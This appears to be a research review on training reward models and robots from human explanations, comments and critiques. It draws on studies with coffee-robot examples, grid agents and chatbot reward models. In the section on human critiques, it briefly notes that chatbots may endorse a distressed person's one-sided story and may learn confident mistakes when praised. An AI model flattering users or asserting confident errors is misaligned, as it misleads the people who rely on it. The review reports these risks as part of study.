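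In most of the tests of EXPAND, a program rather than a person gave the feedback, on a simple taxi game and four Atari games. In the taxi game and Pong, agents whose teacher also marked parts of the image needed about 35 per cent fewer labels to play nearly perfectly than agents that received only "good" and "bad". In Montezuma's Revenge, the marks made no difference. When Guan and colleagues blurred or cropped the images without regard to the marks, the agents did no better than with plain labels, and sometimes did worse. The benefit therefore came from which parts the teacher had marked, not from the extra training images. But EXPAND uses the game's own reward and adjusts the agent's Q-values with the feedback, rather than learning a reward function.

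In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), people mark moments instead of objects. The workshop version, *Tell my why*, explains that a person who does not understand a robot's sensor readings can still point to the steps that decided a comparison between clips. The method calculates how much a slight change to each step would change the predicted reward, then trains the reward model to be most sensitive to the steps the person marked.

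If the coffee robot's owner marks the second when the cup passes over the laptop, the robot can rule out reasons related to the start of the trip. But if the arm also jerked in that second, a spoken reason would show whether the owner objected to the jerk or to the cup being over the laptop, which the mark alone doesn't show.

Karalus tested the method on three simulated walking robots, with 700 comparisons each. The average reward rose faster with marks on all three, but the difference was clear only on Hopper. The robots reached the same final reward with or without marks, so the marks only sped up learning. The teacher was again a program, which computed its marks from an agent that had already learned the task. People's marks may be less consistent.

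### Saying what would be better

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), the person watches one trip instead of two and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". A comparison of two trips gives at most one bit of information. If there are three features and each could go up or down, the person's remark picks out one of six options, which gives up to 2.6 bits.

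The method first has to learn what such remarks mean:

1. It trains on pairs of trips with a sentence that describes how they differ, such as "move faster". Each trip and each sentence becomes a list of numbers, and training makes the sentence's list point in the same direction as the difference between the two trips.
2. When a person comments on a trip, the program adds the remark's numbers to the trip's numbers. The result represents an imaginary trip that follows the advice.
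3. The reward model learns from this as if the person had preferred the imaginary trip to the real one. It also learns to prefer it to the imaginary trips that other remarks would have produced, since the person chose this remark and not those.

In simulation, the first step matched new sentences to the right direction 83 to 85 per cent of the time, so the program would misread about one remark in six. Each training sentence described one feature, so the training did not cover remarks such as "slower near the table", which combines a speed with a place.

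Ten people then taught a real robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan on the stove. Each gave 20 pieces of feedback with each method. They scored the language method 23.9 per cent higher on average across the survey questions, and they rated its resulting trips higher over the course of training (p < 0.05). Unexpectedly, those ratings fell between the fifth and tenth remark. Yang and colleagues suggest that the drop could be due to chance in a small group, or to people rating more leniently at the start.

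### Which kind of feedback withstands mistakes?

These studies each compare one kind of explanation with plain feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. The experiments used ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and road traffic. A program, not people, generated all of the feedback from the true reward.

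With perfect feedback, the two descriptive kinds generally worked best, though demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Metz and colleagues then added random noise. Reward models trained on descriptions were least affected, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents' behaviour, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it made the reward model rely less on pairs in which both options were almost equally good.

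The simulated descriptions were far more precise than anything a person would say, so this result may be less encouraging for state-independent explanations than it looks. The program sorted similar states and actions into up to 10,000 groups and reported the average true reward of each, whereas a person might give one sentence with no number in it, such as "Keep drinks away from electronics." The comparisons were realistic, since each only ranked two clips of up to 50 steps. The noise may also have been more severe for some kinds of feedback than others, because its size depended on the range of rewards in the groups for descriptions and on the ten-point scale for ratings. It had no consistent direction, so the experiment doesn't show how well descriptions would work when the teacher believes something false.

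### When the machine gives the reasons

The robot can also guess the person's reason and let them correct it. In the first example, it might say, "I think you chose B because it was smoother." The owner then only has to recognise a mistake, which may be easier than coming up with the right reason.

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to find mistakes in a learned reward function before they cause harm. In its example, a self-driving car's training data shows drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never shows a dog alone. The car may have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including leaves. All four rules fit the data. For a familiar scene, the car lists how much each feature contributed to the reward. If "dog" contributes nothing, the tester can see that the car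 would not stop for a stray dog, even though the data contains no such scene.

If the tester rejects the explanation, the car offers another based on a different reward function that also fits the data, and the tester says which explanation is closer to the truth. If explanations were random, each answer would rule out half of the remaining candidates on average for a linear reward, so seven answers would rule out over 99 per cent. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 answers for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

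Mahmud and colleagues tested this in five simulated domains and reported no tests with people. The table shows the average reward in two of the domains. In LavaLand, the training data contained no lava but the test did.

| What the agent learned from | Dogs and pedestrians | LavaLand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked trips only | −4.19 | −7.72 |
| Also ranked explanations, with signs | −2.01 | −2.50 |
| Also ranked explanations, without signs | −15.6 | −5.50 |
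| The true reward | −2.00 | −2.50 |

Explanations with signs made the agents nearly perfect. Those without signs showed how much a feature mattered but not whether it was good or bad. In the dog example, the agent did much worse with unsigned explanations than with none, because it learned that dogs were important without learning to stop for them. Collecting more ranked trips was no substitute, since accuracy stopped improving after 128 trips for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

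An explanation by the robot can also prompt better teaching. Merker and colleagues' robot names a neglected feature before it asks for new demonstrations. It identifies this feature by how much it varied across earlier demonstrations. Someone who attends to a laptop when showing the robot how to move a cup keeps the cup at a similar distance from the laptop each time, so a widely varying distance suggests that the person neglected this feature. The robot then says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." In the user study, the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the effect of the sentence, not the robot's ability to find the neglected feature.

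The sentence changed how people taught. Most said afterwards that they had emphasised the named feature, whereas people who had only watched the robot's current behaviour often emphasised the wrong one. But they also paid less attention to the other features, which varied more in their demonstrations. A learner trained on these demonstrations without adjustment performed slightly worse, by 0.017 on the normalised scale. It improved only when it used the new demonstrations mainly to learn the named feature and the old ones to learn the rest.

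When Merker and colleagues applied this weighting to the demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from the robot's assumption about what people were attending to, but only the explanation justified that assumption.

### What reasons cost the teacher

Asking for reasons is worthwhile only if they teach the agent more than plain judgements given in the same time would. Guan and colleagues tested this with people who trained an agent to play a car-racing game for up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,405 plain labels, or 2,026 labels with marked regions, so each explained label took about 19 per cent longer. The agents trained on explained labels still did much better, although there were only three runs of each method. The simulations also favour explanations. If explanations reduce the number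 of labels needed by 30 per cent, each explained label is worth about 1.4 plain ones, which more than makes up for the extra time.

People took 11.3 per cent less time to give comparative remarks than comparisons, even though they had to type the remarks, because they watched one trip instead of two. The time for remarks varied more, however, depending on which trip people had watched. Nine of the ten participants found the language method time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. But eight found comparisons convenient and only six found the language method convenient, perhaps because choosing between two videos doesn't require people to put their judgement into words.

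Merker and colleagues found that the robot's explanation made no statistically significant difference to demonstration time or workload. Demonstrations took 16.6 seconds on average after an explanation and 17.3 without guidance, and people rated their workload at 25.6 and 28.1 out of 100. Five of the 12 participants liked the explanations best, five preferred to watch the robot's current behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to think harder about how to correct it.

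The students in Basu and colleagues' study answered twice as many questions when they gave reasons, and the study did not compare the methods over equal amounts of time. But the students rated the reason questions as useful (5.8 out of 7) and said they would do the extra work to help the car learn. They had only seven features to choose from, and Guan and colleagues' program highlighted the cars and lanes automatically, so people only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. Giving reasons would probably take more effort in a home, where nobody has listed the possible features.

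## Can language models turn free explanations into rewards?

Most methods so far need someone to list the possible features, reasons or key words in advance. A large language model can work with sentences that nobody planned for, such as "The start was fine, but you got too close to my laptop." A sentiment score would reduce this to one number, and a checklist of reasons would lose the part about the start. But the language model's interpretation is also a guess, so errors in the learned reward can come from that interpretation as well as from what the person said.

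### From a comment to labelled states

Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, use a language model to turn free text into labels on individual states. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent follows the best path under its current reward model. A person watches and writes a comment.
2. A program combines the comment with the states the agent visited and the names and positions of landmarks, such as a clock or a sofa.
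3. The language model classifies the comment, for example as a verdict on this path or an instruction for the next one. It then lists the states that the comment refers to and labels each one 1 (good) or 0 (bad).
4. The reward model learns from the labels, and the agent plans a new path.

The classification in step 3 matters because "to the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for where the agent went or a suggestion about where it should go.

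In a small grid, the reward model keeps a separate estimate for each square:

estimated reward = (0.5 + number of good labels) / (1 + number of labels)

One good label raises a square's value from 0.5 to 0.75, and a bad label then returns it to 0.5. For larger tasks, a neural network learns from the labels instead.

### What 26 people wrote

The main experiment had 26 participants, most of them university students. They could see a target path through a grid, but the agent couldn't. Each grid allowed four rounds of feedback, and comments averaged 17 words. The table shows how often the agent then followed the whole path perfectly.

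| Feedback | Perfect paths |
|---|---|
| Comments, after instructions on how to write them | 25.5% |
| Comments, without those instructions | 0% |
| Comparisons of two paths | 0% |
| Overall sentiment of a comment | 0% |
| True label for every visited state | 25.0% |
| True total score for the path | 0% |

People who had received the instructions reduced the agent's error by 42 per cent with a single comment. This was a larger reduction than the true labels produced, because people could point to squares that the agent had not visited yet.

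Without instructions, comments worked about as well as comparisons. People often referred to things that the language model had no information about. One wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although the path and the star were what the agent had to find. Others told the agent to go back to its first attempt, which the prompt did not include.

Participants were told not to use such references or directions like "turn right later", and to comment instead on numbered steps or on positions relative to the furniture. About 71 per cent of the resulting labels were correct. The experiment shows that people can learn to write for this system from a short briefing, but the system did not work well with what they wrote naturally.

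Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube. Ten comments were enough to produce an orange X on the cube, while an agent trained on a hand-written reward got stuck at three of the five squares. But one of the researchers wrote the comments for both tasks, and those for the cube stated the goal explicitly and numbered the faulty states.

### One remark, step by step

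Suppose the coffee robot has just taken path A, and its owner writes, "Keep drinks away from electronics." The remark can lose some of its meaning at every step of being turned into a reward.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The owner puts a worry about spills into five words | The owner doesn't say how long a detour is acceptable |
| Adding context | The program lists the cup's positions and the landmarks | It misses a phone on the table, or has no record of the cup's lid |
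| Classifying | The language model decides what kind of comment this is | It takes a general rule for a complaint about one trip |
| Choosing states | It selects the positions that are too close to electronics | It has to invent a distance for "away" and decide whether a coffee machine counts |
| Labelling | It gives each position a 0 or a 1 | A slight risk and a serious one both get a 0 |
| Fitting | The reward model stores the labels | Someone moves the laptop, and the bad labels stay where it used to be |

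The last problem is especially damaging for state-independent explanations, because the grid version of the method reduces a rule meant for every table to a list of bad squares on the current one. A neural network could learn the rule, but only from examples with the laptop in different places. The system could also store the sentence and have the language model relabel the states whenever the scene changes, though its labels might use a different distance for "away" each time.

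### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Chatbot developers use written explanations too, often to train a *generative reward model*, a language model that critiques two answers before picking the better one. Ordinary training rewards the model only for picking correctly, and with two options it can often do that for a bad reason.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared reward models' critiques with those of human annotators. In one example, the annotator rejected an answer about the French Revolution because it contained historical errors. The reward model also rejected it, but wrote that both answers were factually correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer, its critique did not match the annotator's in 26 per cent of cases. For a smaller specialised model, the figure was 44 per cent. Some of the mismatched critiques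 may still have been valid.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for matching the annotator's main points. A wrong pick earns 0, a correct pick earns 1, and a correct pick with a matching critique earns up to 2. Another language model counts the matches, and the critique qualifies if

2 × matched points / (annotator's points + model's points) > 0.5

If the annotator makes three points and the model makes four, two matches give 4/7, or 0.57, which earns the bonus. One match gives 0.29, which doesn't.

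Few datasets contain human critiques, so another model learns to predict the bonus for the rest. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 per cent without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, but that isn't the mean of its seven scores.) The effect on chatbots was larger. In 52 per cent of comparisons, language-model judges preferred the chatbot whose reward model was trained with the bonus, and in 39 per cent they preferred the one whose reward model was trained without it.

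Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They multiply the reward for the pick by the reward for the reasons, so a correct pick with no matching reason gets no reward. The best of the 19 models they tested recovered only about 40 per cent of the annotators' reasons. Training with the combined reward raised this share from 25 to 37 per cent in their own model, while training on picks alone lowered it.

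Both teams took human critiques from *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset annotated by more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions. A data-labelling company recruited the annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks. Those who reviewed code were also given guidance, such as considering whether it had enough comments. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes the dataset as expert-annotated, so these results are weak evidence of what untrained users would write.

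If the annotators lacked expertise, the bonus could teach the reward model to overlook the same problems they do. Many lay raters don't notice when a chatbot endorses a distressed person's one-sided story. A reward model that pointed this out would get no credit and could even lose its bonus, because each point that doesn't match the annotators' explanations lowers the score. The bonus would also reward the model for reproducing reasons that people made up after they had already made their judgments.

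### Marking the good and bad words

A critique can also show which part of an answer needs to change. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts critiques into rewards for individual tokens. A language model uses the critique to mark phrases in the answer as good or poor. Tokens in good phrases get +1, tokens in poor phrases get −1, and the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to produce the good phrases and less likely to produce the poor ones.

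This works well when the mistake is in a particular place. In one of their examples, the critique of a program identified the faulty line, and the trained model fixed it. Complaints about omissions are harder because missing words cannot receive a reward. In another example, a summary left out a writer's fear of rejection, and the system marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor, although the critique had not objected to either phrase.

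GPT-4o wrote most of the critiques, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. On open-ended questions, only 46 per cent of the tokens that the smaller model marked as poor were also marked by GPT-4o. The chatbot still improved, perhaps because many of the mistakes cancelled out over thousands of answers.

The researchers also tried human critiques, which came with a dataset of Reddit summaries. They measured how much the chatbot's summaries overlapped with human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.286 with human critiques, 0.291 with GPT-4o's and 0.262 with one overall reward per summary. Human critiques therefore gave most of the improvement that GPT-4o's did, at least for short texts that people can easily judge.

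### Learning from comments without a score

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges such methods by how much of a critique they keep, from the full text down to a single number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the full text. They train a chatbot on questions, answers and comments, so that it learns what kind of answer receives each comment. To get a good answer, a user then adds a favourable comment to the question in advance. In symbols, the method aims for:

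P(answer | question, comment) is proportional to P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose a chatbot's answers are correct and concise 10 per cent of the time, correct but wordy 40 per cent of the time, and wrong 50 per cent of the time. The chance of the comment "Correct and concise" is 0.8 for a correct and concise answer, 0.1 for a correct but wordy one, and 0.02 for a wrong one. Given that comment, the chatbot should produce a correct and concise answer 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 62 per cent of the time.

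The method doesn't train on scores, but it still has an implicit reward. Luo and colleagues prove that the formula describes a chatbot that maximises the logarithm of the chance of receiving the comment, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If people often praise confident mistakes, the chatbot will learn to make them. The experiments also used scores to select the favourable comments.

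On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised a small model's average accuracy from 27.0 to 38.7 per cent. A standard method that used numerical scores reached 38.4 per cent. The feedback for both methods came from another language model, GPT-5-nano, which wrote each comment in two styles, one like an ordinary user's and one like a professional reviewer's. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with the user-style comments. The gap may be larger with real non-experts, because GPT-5-nano imitated ordinary users' vague wording but not necessarily their mistakes.

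*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that feedback extracted from real users' conversations increased the share of problems that models resolved by 16 to 27 per cent. However, evaluation was biased against this feedback because it favoured general changes of style over genuine corrections. Developers who rely on such an evaluation could wrongly conclude that users' comments are useless.

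*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. For the grid agent in the first experiment, good labels can at least outweigh a bad one.

### Whose mistake was it?

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes the general problem, in which an agent acts, receives text and tries to maximise a reward that it never observes. To learn from the text, the agent needs an assumption about how the text depends on the reward. When a language model translates the text into labels, this assumption needs two parts:

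P(labels | reward) = sum over remarks of P(remark | reward, what the person saw) × P(labels | remark, context)

The first part, the human model, should cover false beliefs, omissions and careless wording. The second part describes the interpreter's errors. Suppose a person's remarks are right 90 per cent of the time, and the interpreter reads them correctly 80 per cent of the time. If each mistake reverses the label, the label is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Swapping the two error rates gives the same result, so we can't tell from the labels' accuracy whether to brief the person or replace the interpreter.

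Martín-Urcelay and colleagues come closest to separating the teacher's part from the language model's. They gave the same comments to several models, so the teacher's part stayed constant. The table shows the average number of wrong steps, out of ten, after four comments.

| Interpreter | Comments without instructions | Comments with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Sonar-reasoning | 4.5 | 2.3 |

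A better interpreter and clearer comments each removed about two wrong steps. The experiment separates unclear wording from the interpreter's misreadings, but it doesn't measure what happens when people are wrong about the goal, because all the participants could see the right path. To measure all three, researchers could ask people to click on the good squares before they write. Comparing the clicks with the true path would reveal false beliefs, and comparing them with the interpreter's labels would show errors introduced by the wording or the interpreter.

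The researchers also checked how often five language models produced the same label from a comment. When all five agreed, the label was correct 84 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when only one model produced it. Discarding labels that fewer than three models produced would therefore remove many errors, but not mistakes in the comments or misreadings that all the models share.

Shared misreadings are likely when a remark leaves something out. An interpreter might take "away" to mean 30 centimetres, which could be a good guess for most owners. But if every robot uses the same language model, the guess becomes a systematic bias across all of them. The labels also don't record where the 30 centimetres came from, so if the interpreter uses that distance to label 20 positions, a neural network treats the labels as 20 pieces of evidence about the owner, although they all depend on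 one assumption.

### Keeping several readings open

A learner can avoid some of these errors by considering more than one reading. Hwang and colleagues do this for remarks such as "Stay away", which leaves out what to stay away from. They give a language model the remark, the person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, then ask what instruction would explain the difference. If the demonstration goes around a laptop, the answer is probably "Stay away from the laptop." If it also avoids a person, the model returns both readings.

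The reward model then trains on each reading as if the person had said it. This preserves the ambiguity but doesn't weight the readings by how likely they are, so a far-fetched reading can count as much as an obvious one.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The system then estimates how much better it could act if it asked a question, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

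Suppose a phone charger also lies on the coffee robot's table, and a path over it would save 1 unit of time. The robot assigns a 70 per cent probability to "electronics" including the charger, in which case crossing it carries a penalty of 2 units, for a net loss of 1. If the owner meant only the laptop, crossing the charger gains 1. Crossing without asking gives an average of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, so the robot should go around if it can't ask. If it asks, it can take the shortcut in the 30 per cent of cases where this is fine, for an average gain of 0.3. It should ask only if the burden on the owner of answering is less than 0.3 units.

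In simulated household tasks, the system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as the system did. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the system often acted without asking first, which would be reasonable for a badly placed cup but not for a spill.

### Do language models ask?

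Language models rarely ask about ambiguity unless developers design a system to make them ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When they simply had to answer, even the models most likely to request clarification did so on only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant background passages made them ask even less often.

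The models in that test, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. More reasoning may help a model settle on one plausible interpretation without giving it new information about what the user meant.

Su and Cardie suggest that training is partly to blame, because annotators reward answers that look helpful. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, change the reward so that models learn to list the possible interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. The models lose reward if they invent extra interpretations of a clear request. A robot could similarly show its owner two planned routes, one over the charger and one around it.

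An interpreter can only offer readings that it can generate. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which could refer to more than one film. A model with information about only one of them has no basis for asking which film is meant. Similarly, if the coffee robot's language model doesn't account for cups with lids, it will give no weight to the possibility that the owner's rule applies only to open cups.

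Even a well-chosen question can get a poor answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the users with a language model given information about what each user wanted. A real owner may never have thought about the charger and may give whichever answer sounds sensible at the time.
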